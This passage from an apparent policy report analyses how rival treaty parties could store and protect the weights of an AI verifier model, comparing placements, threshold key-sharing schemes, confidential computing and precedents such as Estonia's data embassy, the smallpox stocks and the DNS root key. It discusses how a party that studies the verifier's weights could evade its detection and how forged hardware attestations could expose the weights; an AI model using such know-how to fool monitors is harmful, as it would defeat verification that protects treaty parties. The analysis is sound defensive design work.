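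Suppose that N and a second neutral state, M, put their sites two kilometres apart on either side of their shared border. A flood could close both sites, even though no single government has the power to do so.

Technical links are easier to overlook, because two governments with no other ties may depend on the same company. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia Confronts Its Tech Dependence* that Estonia and its Nordic and Baltic partners committed in November 2026 to relying less on a handful of technology suppliers. If N and M both depended on one foreign firm for spare parts and software repairs, that firm's government could gradually degrade both sites without entering either country.

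### Data centres damaged in war

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three of the Russian technology company Yandex's six data centres in four days. Yandex had rehearsed losing one. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports strikes on Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. The three towns are at least about 200 kilometres apart, which is enough to keep a fire from affecting more than one site but gives little protection against an attacker who targets them in turn. The Sasovo site housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers. Ukraine then hit a data centre of Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and one serving the social network VKontakte. The companies have said little about the damage, but customers reported long interruptions to banking, ride-hailing and AI chatbots, and most experts expected repairs to take months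 or years.

Russian law requires companies to store data inside the country, so every copy was within range of the same enemy and relied on the same overstretched air defences. Ukraine had put critical data on servers in allied European countries, which limited the damage when Russia struck Ukrainian data centres, ABC News reports. But the Russian rule also prevents foreign hosts from reading or withholding the data. A treaty body deciding where to put the verifier's weights faces a similar trade-off between exposure to attack and exposure to foreign governments.

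Spreading copies over two countries may not be enough, since Iran's strikes on Amazon in March 2026 reached both the UAE and Bahrain. The parties should look for hosts that are unlikely to be drawn into the same war, even one unrelated to the treaty. Haranas reports that, according to Amazon, the strikes disrupted power to its equipment and firefighting caused water damage, so a machine that survived the explosion could still fail.

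Political distance also makes it riskier for a party to block access to the verifier. A can close a site on its own soil and blame the cooling system, as in the earlier example. But A would have to attack a third country to close a site in N by force, which nobody would mistake for a technical fault.

### Four ways to place plain copies

The table compares four placements. Each site holds a plain copy and can carry out an inspection alone. Each host controls its own site. "Take the weights" means copying them without having to break in. Outside thieves threaten every site, as before.

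| Plain copies at | Who alone can deny use, and to whom | Who can take the weights | What one collusion changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| N only | N, to both A and B | N | If N sides with A, A gets the weights and B loses the verifier |
| A and B | Nobody can deny the other side the model | A and B | No third custodian can tip the balance, but either side can pass the weights to an ally |
| A, B and N | Nobody | A, B and N | If N sides with A, B keeps its own copy but loses the neutral site |
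| N and M | Nobody | N and M | If N sides with A, A gets the weights but B can still use M. If N and M act together, they can shut out both A and B |

A plain copy gives party B the best protection it can have against a shutdown, because B needs nobody's permission to run it. But the copy isn't confidential from B, since nobody can stop B from studying it for as long as it likes. Better guards don't help, because they work for B. The earlier calculations gave each site a 2 per cent yearly risk of theft, but the chance that B can obtain the weights from its own copy is 100 per cent from the day of delivery.

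The best placement depends on how well the verifier works against someone who has studied its weights, so the parties need to test this before they can choose sensibly. Under the earlier guess, the verifier catches 80 per cent of violations, or 30 per cent if the violator has the weights. With a single copy at N and a 2 per cent chance that A has stolen it, B catches 0.98 × 80 + 0.02 × 30 = 79 per cent of A's violations whenever N cooperates. If A and B both hold plain copies, B never has to ask N, but it catches only 30 per cent. This is better for B only if N would refuse more than 62 per cent of inspections, since 79 × (1 − 0.62) ≈ 30. If studying the weights lowered the detection rate only to 78 per cent, B would do better with its own copy once N refused more than about one inspection in forty.

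These figures make the placement at A and B look better than it is, because they assume that B's copy will have A's records to read. To inspect A, someone has to bring the verifier and A's records together. If A sends its records to B's site, B may be able to read A's secrets, but if the verifier runs at A's site, A can tamper with it or shut it down. A can withhold its records under any of the four placements, but it has a reasonable excuse when the only alternative to its own site is one that B controls. A neutral site removes that excuse. This is the main reason to add N in the table's third row, since A and B already have the weights and N's copy doesn't stop them from studying their own.

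The parties could use two different models, with B holding the one that inspects A, and A holding the one that inspects B. Neither would have the weights of the model it would need to fool to hide a violation. But A would have to accept findings from a model it had never been allowed to examine, held by a rival with a motive to make it accuse A. N could test both models and record their hashes, but A would have to trust N's testing, and the parties would still need to settle where to bring the records and the model together.

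Two neutral hosts would be the best arrangement if both were equally distant from A and B. Only two custodians would have the weights, neither would be a rival, and B could still get an inspection if one refused. But few states are equally distant from two great powers. Suppose N leans towards A, and M leans towards B. Each side can then expect at least one host to allow an inspection, but each host may also pass the weights to the side it favours. If both do, A and B have the weights, just as they would if they held their own copies. Hosts with no close ties to either side are less likely to leak the weights but may be easier to intimidate. The parties would therefore benefit from considering what A or B could threaten each candidate with, as well as which side it favours.

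### Estonia's data embassy

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Estonia looked for somewhere abroad to keep the data its government depends on. It wanted full control and jurisdiction over the data, so it decided to set up a "data embassy", a room of servers in Luxembourg, Euronews (2019) reports. e-Estonia (2020), a government information service, lists ten strategic datasets for backup there. The site can run critical services as well as store data, according to e-Estonia's *Data embassy*.

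The June 2017 *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* gives the room the kind of legal immunity an embassy has and requires Luxembourg to protect it as well as its own premises. Luxembourg's officials may enter only with Estonia's approval, but in a fire or other emergency requiring immediate action, they may presume approval. For rival states, this exception would be a serious weakness. A host could start a small fire or falsely report smoke to get a few minutes alone with a live site. The parties could let firefighters in without waiting for permission if opening the door made the machines erase their decryption keys, as tamper-sensitive chips would.

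Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, which would probably give a treaty body enough time to prepare a new site. Sudden disputes are harder to deal with. The agreement sends unresolved disputes to three arbitrators. Each country has two months to appoint one, and if the panel is still incomplete after three months, either country can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to fill it. In the earlier example of a 30-day training run, B needed a finding by day 20. A panel like this could rule that N had broken its promise, but A would have finished training before the third arbitrator was appointed.

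The agreement also covers the case where Luxembourg can't tell who represents Estonia, as might happen after an invasion. Luxembourg must then guard the data like its own archives and give it only to a legal representative of Estonia. Luxembourg would have to decide who that was, so even a carefully written agreement leaves the host some power over access.

Estonia has not had to govern from Luxembourg, so the arrangement is untested in the emergency it is meant for. Estonia evidently wants more protection. It is moving public services to the cloud so that it could run them from abroad under occupation, according to Cerulus and O'Regan (2026), in *L'Estonia ha un piano digitale per difendersi dalla Russia*. *Estonia builds cloud government backup in case of Russian invasion* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) calls the planned result a "digital twin" of the state's systems.

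Monaco covers only two square kilometres, which is too small to keep copies far apart at home, so it followed Estonia and signed its own agreement with Luxembourg in 2021, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Estonia and Monaco have separate legal control over their data, but a war or a long power cut in Luxembourg could affect both.

Legal scholars disagree about how much independence such a site provides. Mando Rachovitsa argues that well-designed treaties and technology let a state exercise sovereignty over its data held abroad, as summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026). Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* warns that the Global South could end up with familiar dependencies under the name of sovereignty. Both can be right, since a friendly host may give a small state far more security than it could build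 at home and still be able to cut it off. The larger difference for a shared verifier is ownership. Estonia is the sole owner of its data and decides who may use it, so Luxembourg has no rival claimant to satisfy. N would have at least two owners, and they would disagree most when one of them asked for an inspection.

### Ukraine's transfer of state data in 2022

Ukraine made a similar move in a hurry. Its law required certain government data to stay on servers inside the country until parliament relaxed the rule a week before the Russian invasion, according to Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine’s data to preserve its present and build its future*. A law passed under martial law lets state bodies use cloud servers abroad for their systems and public registers, according to the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament.

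Ukraine's digital ministry told dev.ua that Amazon delivered portable storage units within 48 hours of the invasion (*Foreign providers have provided state registries with access to the cloud*). The units are the size of a suitcase. Once they were full, Amazon took them out of the country and uploaded the contents to its cloud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022). An official said in GigaLaw's *Ukrainian Government Officials Start Storing Data Outside Country* that about 150 government registers, or backups of them, had been moved abroad or were under discussion for a move.

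The transfer soon proved useful. Early in the war, Russian missiles damaged a government data centre whose data Ukraine had already moved abroad, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Amid Russian invasion, Ukrainian government moves data to Poland*. Ukraine's digital minister said Amazon had saved the government and the economy, but he was thanking a company that had helped his country a great deal, so the surviving data is better evidence of the transfer's value than his praise.

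Foreign companies offered Ukraine 10 million gigabytes of storage, according to dev.ua. That is enough for 10,000 copies of a one-terabyte set of model weights. The obstacle had been legal permission, which a treaty can grant years in advance.

Moving copies just before an attack would be a problem for a treaty body. When Ukraine's officials sent disks across the border, everyone with a claim to the data wanted the disks to leave. But if N's staff drove off with the weights a week before an expected attack, A and B would have trouble telling an evacuation from a theft. N might also invent the danger to get a copy away from the inspectors. The parties should therefore deliver copies to every site they may need while relations are calm, and ban moving readable copies in a crisis.

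Ukraine also had hosts it could trust, or at least had to trust. It put some data in a private cloud in Poland and negotiated with France and Estonia. Data Center Dynamics reports that the talks included whether a host would help defend the data against a cyberattack. Ukraine may have given its allies and their companies some chance to read or withhold its records, but it was trying to escape a different danger. A and B have no common enemy that would make the host's access seem minor by comparison.

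### The smallpox stocks

The last stocks of smallpox virus are a closer parallel, because two rivals hold them. In 1975, 75 laboratories kept the virus, according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*. By 1984 only two did, one in Moscow and one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The reduction was meant to prevent accidental release. If each laboratory had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident in a year, going from 75 laboratories to two would have lowered the yearly chance of at least one accident from about 7 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

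In the table's terms, the virus is at A and B. Neither the United States nor Russia can deny it to the other, and each could secretly use its stock to make a weapon. The World Health Organization (WHO) inspects both laboratories but runs neither. Its 2017 inspection report on the CDC states that the CDC remains responsible for storing the virus safely.

The holders of the smallpox virus have kept a good deal of freedom. In September 1994 Russia moved its collection from Moscow to VECTOR, a research centre near Novosibirsk, under a joint order from Russian ministries and other national bodies. *40 Years without Smallpox* (Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, 2017), written by two VECTOR employees, reports that WHO inspected the new facilities in 1995 and registered the repository in 1997, almost three years after the virus arrived. The move was not secret, since a WHO committee had just chosen VECTOR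 as one of two sites for storing the virus's DNA. For a verifier, the parties could forbid any move until all of them have approved the new site, and treat a breach as grounds for replacing the model.

WHO is supposed to inspect each laboratory every two years, but its *Variola virus repository safety inspections* records longer gaps. VECTOR went four years and eight months without an inspection, from February 2019 to October 2023, which included the pandemic and the start of the full-scale war in Ukraine. The CDC went three years, from 2019 to 2022. WHO usually schedules visits after a laboratory has shut down and decontaminated for annual maintenance, so that inspectors can enter areas that are normally hard to reach. This timing helps them check valves and air filters, but it would also give a custodian months to hide any wrongdoing.

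The arrangement has nevertheless survived a political break. The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026 and said it would deal with the organisation only as needed to complete its exit, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). Three months later, WHO inspectors spent five days at the CDC. They found nothing that needed immediate correction and asked for a follow-up plan, according to the summary of WHO's 2026 report. The visit may have gone ahead because each country wants the other's stock inspected and would have trouble demanding that if it turned inspectors away from its own. Thomas Frieden, a former CDC director, had warned that the United States would need to belong to WHO if it wanted to inspect the Russian laboratory, according to a press report reposted as Talk With Rattan's *Trump’s W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025).

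The inspectors see only the smallpox stocks they know about. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, recounts that six forgotten vials from the 1950s were found in a Maryland laboratory in 2014. *The Role of Brincidofovir in Preparation for a Potential Smallpox Outbreak* reports that an American intelligence review concluded that four countries, including Iraq and North Korea, held undeclared stocks. That finding is hard to check, and such suspicions give each known holder a reason to keep its own supply.

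The holders have also never given up the virus. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov write that a WHO committee decided in 1986 that they should destroy it, and that WHO's members have repeatedly postponed the date. Asher reports that a 2010 review for WHO found no essential public health purpose for the stocks, but WHO's advisers now favour keeping them for research on smallpox and the related disease mpox. Member states endorsed that view in 2024 and plan another review by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. These four decades of delay suggest that the custodians of a retired verifier will always be able to think of a use for it, so its destruction date has to be binding from the start.

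### The Svalbard seed vault

Secrecy matters much less for the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in 2008 inside a mountain on an Arctic archipelago. Gene banks, which preserve crop varieties, store duplicates of their seeds there. Each bank still owns the seeds it deposits, and only that bank can withdraw them.

The war in Syria cut off an international agricultural research centre from its gene bank near Aleppo, so in 2015 the centre withdrew some of its duplicates from the Svalbard vault. It grew new plants from them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later sent fresh seeds back to the vault. In 2016 water leaked into the vault's entrance tunnel and froze there without reaching the seeds. Norway then rebuilt the tunnel to keep water out.

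The Svalbard seed vault keeps depositors' seeds far from wars and disasters at home, but Norway could cut off every depositor's access at once. Depositors can accept this because they also keep seeds at home and sometimes at a third gene bank. The main drawback of extra copies is the expense. A thief would gain almost nothing by stealing a packet of wheat seeds, since gene banks give samples to breeders and researchers. For the same reason, the parties could keep extra copies of a published verifier with little risk from theft.

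If the weights must stay secret, the Svalbard seed vault's rule that only the depositor can withdraw a box is a less useful model. The rule works because each box has one depositor. If Syria's government and its opponents had owned a box together, Norway would have had to decide which of them could withdraw it.

### Checking what a custodian has done with a copy

A custodian can copy weights without leaving a trace more easily than seeds or viruses. Duplicating a terabyte of weights takes minutes. A seed bank that wants more wheat has to plant it and wait for a harvest, and growing smallpox virus takes live material and a laboratory that can contain it. Counting packets or vials can't prove that a holder hasn't secretly made more, but growing them takes time and inspectors can look for signs of it.

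A visit like WHO's could therefore confirm that the file at A still matches the agreed hash and that the doors lock, but it could not rule out a second copy in a military laboratory. Surveillance of the machines would help only if A could not turn it off or get around it, which is hard to ensure in a building A owns. If A holds a plain copy, the parties should assume from the start that A has another.

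Smallpox control is starting to face the same problem. WHO's advisers wanted scientists to sequence the virus's genome before the planned destruction of the stocks, so that the information would survive. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov report that the first strain Russian scientists sequenced has 185,578 pairs of DNA letters. At two bits per pair, the sequence takes up about 46 kilobytes, less than many photographs. In 2016 Canadian researchers produced live horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered by post, according to *The Role of Brincidofovir in Preparation for a Potential Smallpox Outbreak*. Turning a genome into a virus still takes skilled people and a well-equipped laboratory, whereas running a stolen verifier takes only suitable computers, which any state that needs an AI treaty already has.

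Inspections and immunity agreements can discourage a host from closing a site or letting outsiders in, but they can't undo what the host learns from an unencrypted file. If the parties want a custodian to store the weights without being able to use them, they have to give it an encrypted copy and withhold the key.

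## Encrypted copies with divided keys

After encrypting the weights, the custodians must still protect a 32-byte key. If N alone holds the key, N can refuse to hand it over, but if A, B and N each hold the whole key, any of them can read the weights. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes the same dilemma for keys in general. A single accident, death or act of sabotage can cause the loss of a key kept in only one well-guarded place. Storing copies elsewhere avoids that but "increases the danger of security breaches", and encrypting the key only creates another key to protect.

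Shamir's solution, a threshold scheme, splits a key into n shares so that any k of them recover it and fewer reveal nothing. George Blakley published a different scheme in the same year, which Shamir judged somewhat less efficient. Three parties can get the same result with padlocks. If a vault has three locks and each party has the keys to a different two, any two parties can open it and nobody can open it alone. But in a textbook puzzle that Shamir cites, letting any six of eleven scientists open a cabinet takes 462 locks, with 252 keys for each scientist.

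### How a threshold scheme works

In a 2-of-3 scheme, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each of the three shareholders gets one other point on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two shareholders can recover the secret, but one alone can't because any number of lines pass through a single point.

Suppose the secret is 7. A sealed machine picks a random slope, say 3, and calculates 7 + 3x for x = 1, 2 and 3, which gives 10, 13 and 16. It then divides each result by 11 and keeps the remainder, so A gets 10, B gets 2 and N gets 5.

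To recover the secret, B and N subtract B's share from N's to get the slope, 5 − 2 = 3. B's point is two steps from the axis, so they go back two steps and get 2 − 2 × 3 = −4. Adding 11 brings this into the range 0 to 10 and gives the secret, 7.

A alone knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 10. The secret could be 7 with a slope of 3, or 8 with a slope of 2. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so A has learned nothing about the secret and a faster computer wouldn't help. The remainders are essential because without them B would hold 13, the secret plus twice the slope, and would know that the secret is odd.

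For a threshold of three, the machine uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. For higher thresholds, it uses polynomials of higher degree. For a real key, it replaces 11 with a prime number slightly larger than 2²⁵⁶. Each share is then about as long as the key, short enough to write on a sheet of paper.

### The odds with a divided key

The table applies the earlier figures, d = 10 per cent and q = 2 per cent, to each share. It assumes that everyone, including the thief, already has the encrypted file, so only the key matters. A 2-of-3 key is unrecoverable if at least two shares are unavailable, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent. The same formula, with 0.02 in place of 0.1 and 0.98 in place of 0.9, gives the chance that a thief gets at least two shares. In the last two columns, A is hostile and either withholds its share or tries to steal the others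 it needs.

| Arrangement | Unavailable | Stolen within a year | Unavailable if A refuses | Stolen if A is the thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain copy at N | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| 2-of-2 key: A and B | 19% | 0.04% | 100% | 2% |
| 2-of-3 key: A, B and N | 2.8% | 0.12% | 19% | 4.0% |
| 3-of-5 key: A, B and three neutrals | 0.86% | 0.008% | 5.2% | 0.23% |
| 4-of-7 key: A, B and five neutrals | 0.27% | 0.0005% | 1.6% | 0.015% |

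If shares fail independently, both a 2-of-3 and a 3-of-5 key carry less risk of theft and less risk of unavailability than a single plain copy, which no number of plain copies can achieve. On the earlier scale, where lower scores are better, two plain copies score 5.0 if theft and unavailability are equally bad, a 2-of-3 key scores 2.9 and a 3-of-5 key scores 0.9. If unavailability is ten times worse than theft, three plain copies score 6.9, slightly better than a 3-of-5 key at 8.6, but a 4-of-7 key scores 2.7.

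The 2-of-3 scheme looks much worse when A is hostile, which is the case the treaty exists for. B then needs both its own share and N's, while A, which already has its own share, needs to steal only one of those two. One plain copy at N would be better for B on both availability and theft risk, although the scheme does still stop N from reading the weights on its own. The parties need at least five shareholders to beat the single copy in every column.

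The encrypted standby sites described earlier can't start without the key, so these odds affect them too. Suppose A closes the main site and withholds its share of the key, and the standby is itself unusable 10 per cent of the time. The standby then fails to start 27 per cent of the time with a 2-of-3 key and 15 per cent with a 3-of-5 key.

Common causes of failure weaken divided keys just as they weaken spare copies. If half of the theft risk comes from a flaw that exposes every shareholder, the chance that a thief gets the key within a year is about 1 per cent with either 2-of-3 or 3-of-5, so the two extra shareholders add almost no protection against theft. Thieves breached shareholders together in the 2022 hack of the Ronin bridge, a cryptocurrency service. But custodians can vary how they store shares much more easily than how they run verifiers. One can keep its share on paper in a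 safe, another on a smartcard and a third in a tamper-resistant device, because the storage methods don't have to match.

### How many shareholders the parties need

Suppose the parties want to be able to unlock the file even if x of the n shareholders refuse to help, and to keep it locked even if y thieves among them pool their shares. Then n − x shareholders must be enough to unlock the file, and y must not be. So n − x has to be greater than y, and the smallest possible number of shareholders is x + y + 1, with a threshold of y + 1. This argument doesn't depend on polynomials, so better cryptography can't reduce that number.

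Protection against one refusal and one thief therefore takes three shareholders. With only A and B, either can take the weights if one share unlocks the file, and either can block an inspection if unlocking takes both. Adding N as a third shareholder solves this unless N sides with A, because the two of them then have enough shares to read the weights and B doesn't have enough to use the verifier.

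To protect against any two shareholders acting together, the parties need 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 shareholders and a threshold of three shares. Suppose each neutral state has a 5 per cent chance of siding with A. With one neutral, A has a 5 per cent chance of getting its way. With three neutrals, A needs two of them, which has a probability of 0.7 per cent if they decide independently. They may not, since a great power can threaten all three small states at once. A and B cannot reach five by themselves, because the shareholders must be independent of one another. If A gave a share to each of ten ministries, its government could quickly collect all ten.

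In a 3-of-5 scheme, the three neutrals could also unlock the weights without either A or B. Shamir describes how to prevent this sort of thing by giving some shareholders more than one point on the curve. Suppose A and B get two points each, the neutrals get one each, and recovery takes four. A and B can then unlock the weights together, and either can do it with two neutrals, but the neutrals can't do it alone. The drawback is that if A refuses and B has lost its points, the weights can't be recovered.

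Shamir thought threshold schemes ideal where "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests must cooperate", but warned that giving each member a veto could paralyse the group. This happened in the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers. Members voted online from 17 October to 16 November, according to IACR (2025). Three trustees each held part of the key, and all three were needed to count the votes, so that no two could collude. Nobody could read the result because one trustee had irretrievably lost a private key, according to the association's statement, which Gutmann (2025) reproduced in *When your security is too secure*.

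A scheme with three shareholders that protects against two colluders cannot survive the loss of even one share. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the association reran the election from 21 November to 20 December with a threshold of two out of three. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that two trustees could now collude. Adding a fourth trustee and keeping the threshold at three would have stopped two colluders and also survived one loss. If each trustee has a 1 per cent chance of losing a share, a 3-of-3 scheme fails about 3 per cent of the time and a 3-of-4 scheme about 0.06 per cent. Turner reports that the association also introduced clearer written procedures for trustees and replaced the one who had resigned.

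The association's members could vote again. But if the custodians of a verifier lost too many shares of a key, every copy encrypted with that key would be useless, and they would need either a copy encrypted with another key or a new model.

### Splitting the weights themselves

The parties could split the file of weights instead of the key. *CDStore* (Li, Qin and Lee, 2015) compares several ways to do this, starting with Rabin's information dispersal, which is designed to save space. In a simple version, a machine splits the weights into pairs, and if a pair is 3 and 4, A stores 3, B stores 4 and N stores their sum, 7. Any two parties can work out the pair, and each stores only half a terabyte for a terabyte of weights. But A and B can each read half the weights. Rabin's method can mix the data more thoroughly, but Li and colleagues still rate its confidentiality as zero, because even one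 piece reveals something about the file. RAND warned that a tenth of a model's weights might be useful to a thief, so half is too much to expose.

Ramp schemes mix in random data to hide more of the file. For example, a scheme might give five custodians half a terabyte each, so that any two learn nothing, any three learn half of the file and any four recover all of it. PASIS, a research storage system from Carnegie Mellon University, let users choose among threshold schemes of this general kind.

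Chou and Kliewer (2024), in *Secure Distributed Storage*, worked out how much space such leaks can save. If any τ custodians must be able to recover the file, and any z of them may learn at most a fraction α of it, each has to store at least

max( (1 − α) / (τ − z), 1/τ )

times the size of the file, provided that the leak depends only on how many custodians collude and not on which ones. For a 2-of-3 scheme with no leak, this gives a full terabyte each. Letting a single custodian learn a tenth of the weights reduces it to 0.9 terabytes. Disks are cheap, so saving a tenth of one isn't worth giving each custodian what may be a usable part of the model.

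Encrypting the file and splitting only the key is usually simpler. Li and colleagues describe a version that also disperses the encrypted file, which takes 1.5 terabytes in total for a 2-of-3 scheme, plus 96 bytes for the key shares. A treaty body would probably do better to give every custodian the whole encrypted file, for three terabytes in total. Two of the files could then be destroyed without harm. With dispersed pieces, a custodian would need half a terabyte from another site to start a standby, which takes ten months under a limit of 50 gigabytes a month.

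### Decrypting the weights at a live site

All these schemes protect the weights in storage, but a live site has to decrypt them. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), computing on encrypted data is not yet practical at the scale AI needs. The places that reassemble or decrypt data therefore have to be trustworthy, as Memmi, Kapusta and colleagues note in *Data Protection* (2016).

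Confidential computing is meant to reduce this exposure by decrypting the weights only inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected region that Duddu and He used. The hardware signs an attestation, which is a statement identifying the software running in the region. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe systems that release a decryption key only to a region with the right attestation.

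The parties could combine this with a divided key. When B wants an inspection, the live site starts the approved software and sends its attestation to B and N. If the software's hash matches the one in the treaty, B and N each encrypt their share of the key so that only the attested software can read it. The software combines the shares, decrypts the weights and carries out the inspection, then erases both the key and the weights. Neither B nor N sees the whole key.

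RAND wanted this kind of protection for SL4 and SL5, with safeguards against physical attack and a key that the protected region generates and stores. A key that exists only inside one machine is lost if that machine is destroyed, so the parties would have to let the region export shares of the key when it creates it.

In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from the protected regions of Intel and AMD chips. They put a device between the server's processor and its memory and recorded the traffic, according to SecurityWeek. The device cost less than $1,000, The Hacker News (2025) reports, and the attack worked even on fully updated machines. It came weeks after two other attacks on such hardware. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

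The stolen keys included some that sign attestations, which the researchers could also use to defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. A dishonest host could therefore run its own software and present a forged attestation for the approved version. B and N would find nothing wrong with the attestation and would send the host their shares of the key. Dividing the key doesn't protect the weights from the host of a live site unless something else keeps the host's technicians away from the machine.

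The parties could build the machine together, lock it in a cage and post guards from A and B beside it whenever it is running. They could also decrypt the weights only for inspections. Twelve inspections of five days each would expose the weights for 60 days a year, which would cut an outside thief's chance of stealing them from 2 per cent to about 0.3 per cent if the risk is proportional to time. Limiting decryption does much less against a dishonest host, who needs only one session to steal the weights.

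### The root key of the domain name system

The best-documented divided key protects the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures protect these translations from forgery, and one root key is at the top of the chain of signatures. According to Duero's *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Rollover*, an affiliate of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, keeps the root key at sites in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

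IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to be present to switch on the tamper-resistant device that holds the root key. Each site also keeps encrypted backups, and recovering the key that decrypts them takes five of seven shares. The officers and the people who hold the shares come from separate organisations with no ties to the operator. With d and q at their usual values, the three-of-seven threshold could not be met 0.02 per cent of the time, and the five-of-seven threshold 2.6 per cent of the time. Thieves would meet the three-of-seven threshold in about 0.03 per cent of years, and the five-of-seven threshold in about one year in 15 million.

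Different thresholds make sense because the officers can only have the device sign with the key, whereas the shareholders can help rebuild the key on new hardware. A treaty body could likewise set a low threshold for putting questions to a verifier already running in a sealed machine and a higher one for decrypting the weights anywhere else.

The policy also requires the operator to send backups to every site before using a new key. If the operator loses track of any package in transit, it must never use that key. No single courier may carry enough temporary shares to rebuild the key.

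Rival states could not copy the whole arrangement. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the safe deposit boxes that hold the officers' smartcards if the officers can't attend, provided the drilling is filmed. Every card has the same PIN, which is printed in the public policy. The operator could therefore use the key without the officers if it was willing to break its own rules in front of auditors. That is acceptable when the officers are a check on a trusted operator, but A and B would each have to keep their shares on their own territory.

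Both sites are also in the United States, so one government could close both. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a US government diagram from 2008, shows an alternative in which two or more organisations would each hold a fragment of the root key. This is closer to what a treaty needs than today's single operator with outside officers.

The root key's schedule would also be too slow for inspections. The operator must be able to hold a signing ceremony at 30 days' notice, and it plans most ceremonies much further ahead. In December, Foley (2025) announced one for 30 April 2026. In the earlier example of a 30-day training run, the verifier could be down for ten days at most, so the people holding its key shares would have to be on call.

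If the operator loses the root key completely, it can recover by generating and publishing a new one, which the custodians of an encrypted verifier could not do.

### Losing, refreshing and destroying shares

The holder of a key share may not notice for years that it is missing or unreadable. The DNS policy therefore requires a yearly inventory in which each holder proves possession. Suppose each share has a 2 per cent chance of disappearing in a year. If nobody checks, a 2-of-3 key has an 8.8 per cent chance of becoming unrecoverable within ten years. If the parties check every year and replace any missing shares, the chance falls to 1.2 per cent.

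A shareholder can also hand in a false share. The machine then calculates the wrong key, and the decrypted file doesn't match the agreed hash. Li and colleagues describe the simple remedy of trying other combinations of shares until one works. With three shares there are only three pairs to try. If A lies and the other two are honest, the pair from B and N gives the right key, so A gains no more by lying than by refusing to hand in a share.

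Theft adds up over time in the same way as loss. A thief who takes A's share one year and N's five years later has the key. Shamir points out that shareholders can prevent this by changing their shares without changing the secret. In the earlier example, where the shares were 10, 2 and 5, the parties pick a second line through the origin, such as 4x, and add its values to their shares. After they take remainders, A has 3, B has 10 and N has 6. Any two of these new shares still give the secret, 7. But a thief who combines A's old share with B's new one, both 10, gets a flat line and the wrong secret, 10.

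If the parties refresh the shares every year, a thief has to get two within the same year. Over ten years, this cuts the risk from 8.8 to 1.2 per cent, the same figures as for lost shares. Refreshing works only if custodians destroy their old shares, because two old shares from the same year still give the current key. It also lets the parties replace a custodian. If N leaves the treaty, they can issue new shares to A, B and N's successor, and N's old share is then useless without another old share from the same year.

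The shareholders can retire a verifier for good by destroying the key, and they don't all have to cooperate. A 2-of-3 key is gone once any two shareholders destroy their shares, and a k-of-n key is gone once n − k + 1 do. This makes it easier for the parties to keep to a destruction date, since one custodian who secretly keeps a share can do nothing with it. But it also lets A and N lock B out permanently, so B should insist that no one destroys a share before the successor is working.

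The DNS operator put a new root key into service on 11 October 2026 and is due to revoke the old one on 11 January 2027, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Its policy forbids archiving old private keys. Once a key has been out of use for 30 days, the operator must destroy it at the next ceremony at each site. A treaty body that wanted to keep an old verifier for disputes would need an exception to such a rule, with its own expiry date.

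### Whether encrypted weights stay secret for decades

Destroying the key does not help if someone later breaks the cipher. If each of five encrypted copies has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen each year, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will be stolen within ten years. If A is a custodian, it has a copy from the start. The parties should therefore assume that their rivals already have the encrypted file.

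AI has made it harder to predict how long a cipher will last. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that its model Mythos had found a better attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. The attack covers seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in AES-128 and is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous one, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). It still requires the victim to encrypt an impractically large amount of text chosen by the attacker. The cryptographer JP Aumasson considers the attack no threat to AES, and suggests in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) that Mythos's failure to find a stronger one may be more significant.

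The custodians would use a 256-bit AES key. Even if someone could find it 800 times faster than by trying every key, the search would still take about 2²⁴⁶ steps. Nobody has proved that AES is secure, but people have been trying to break it for more than two decades, and now AI models have tried too.

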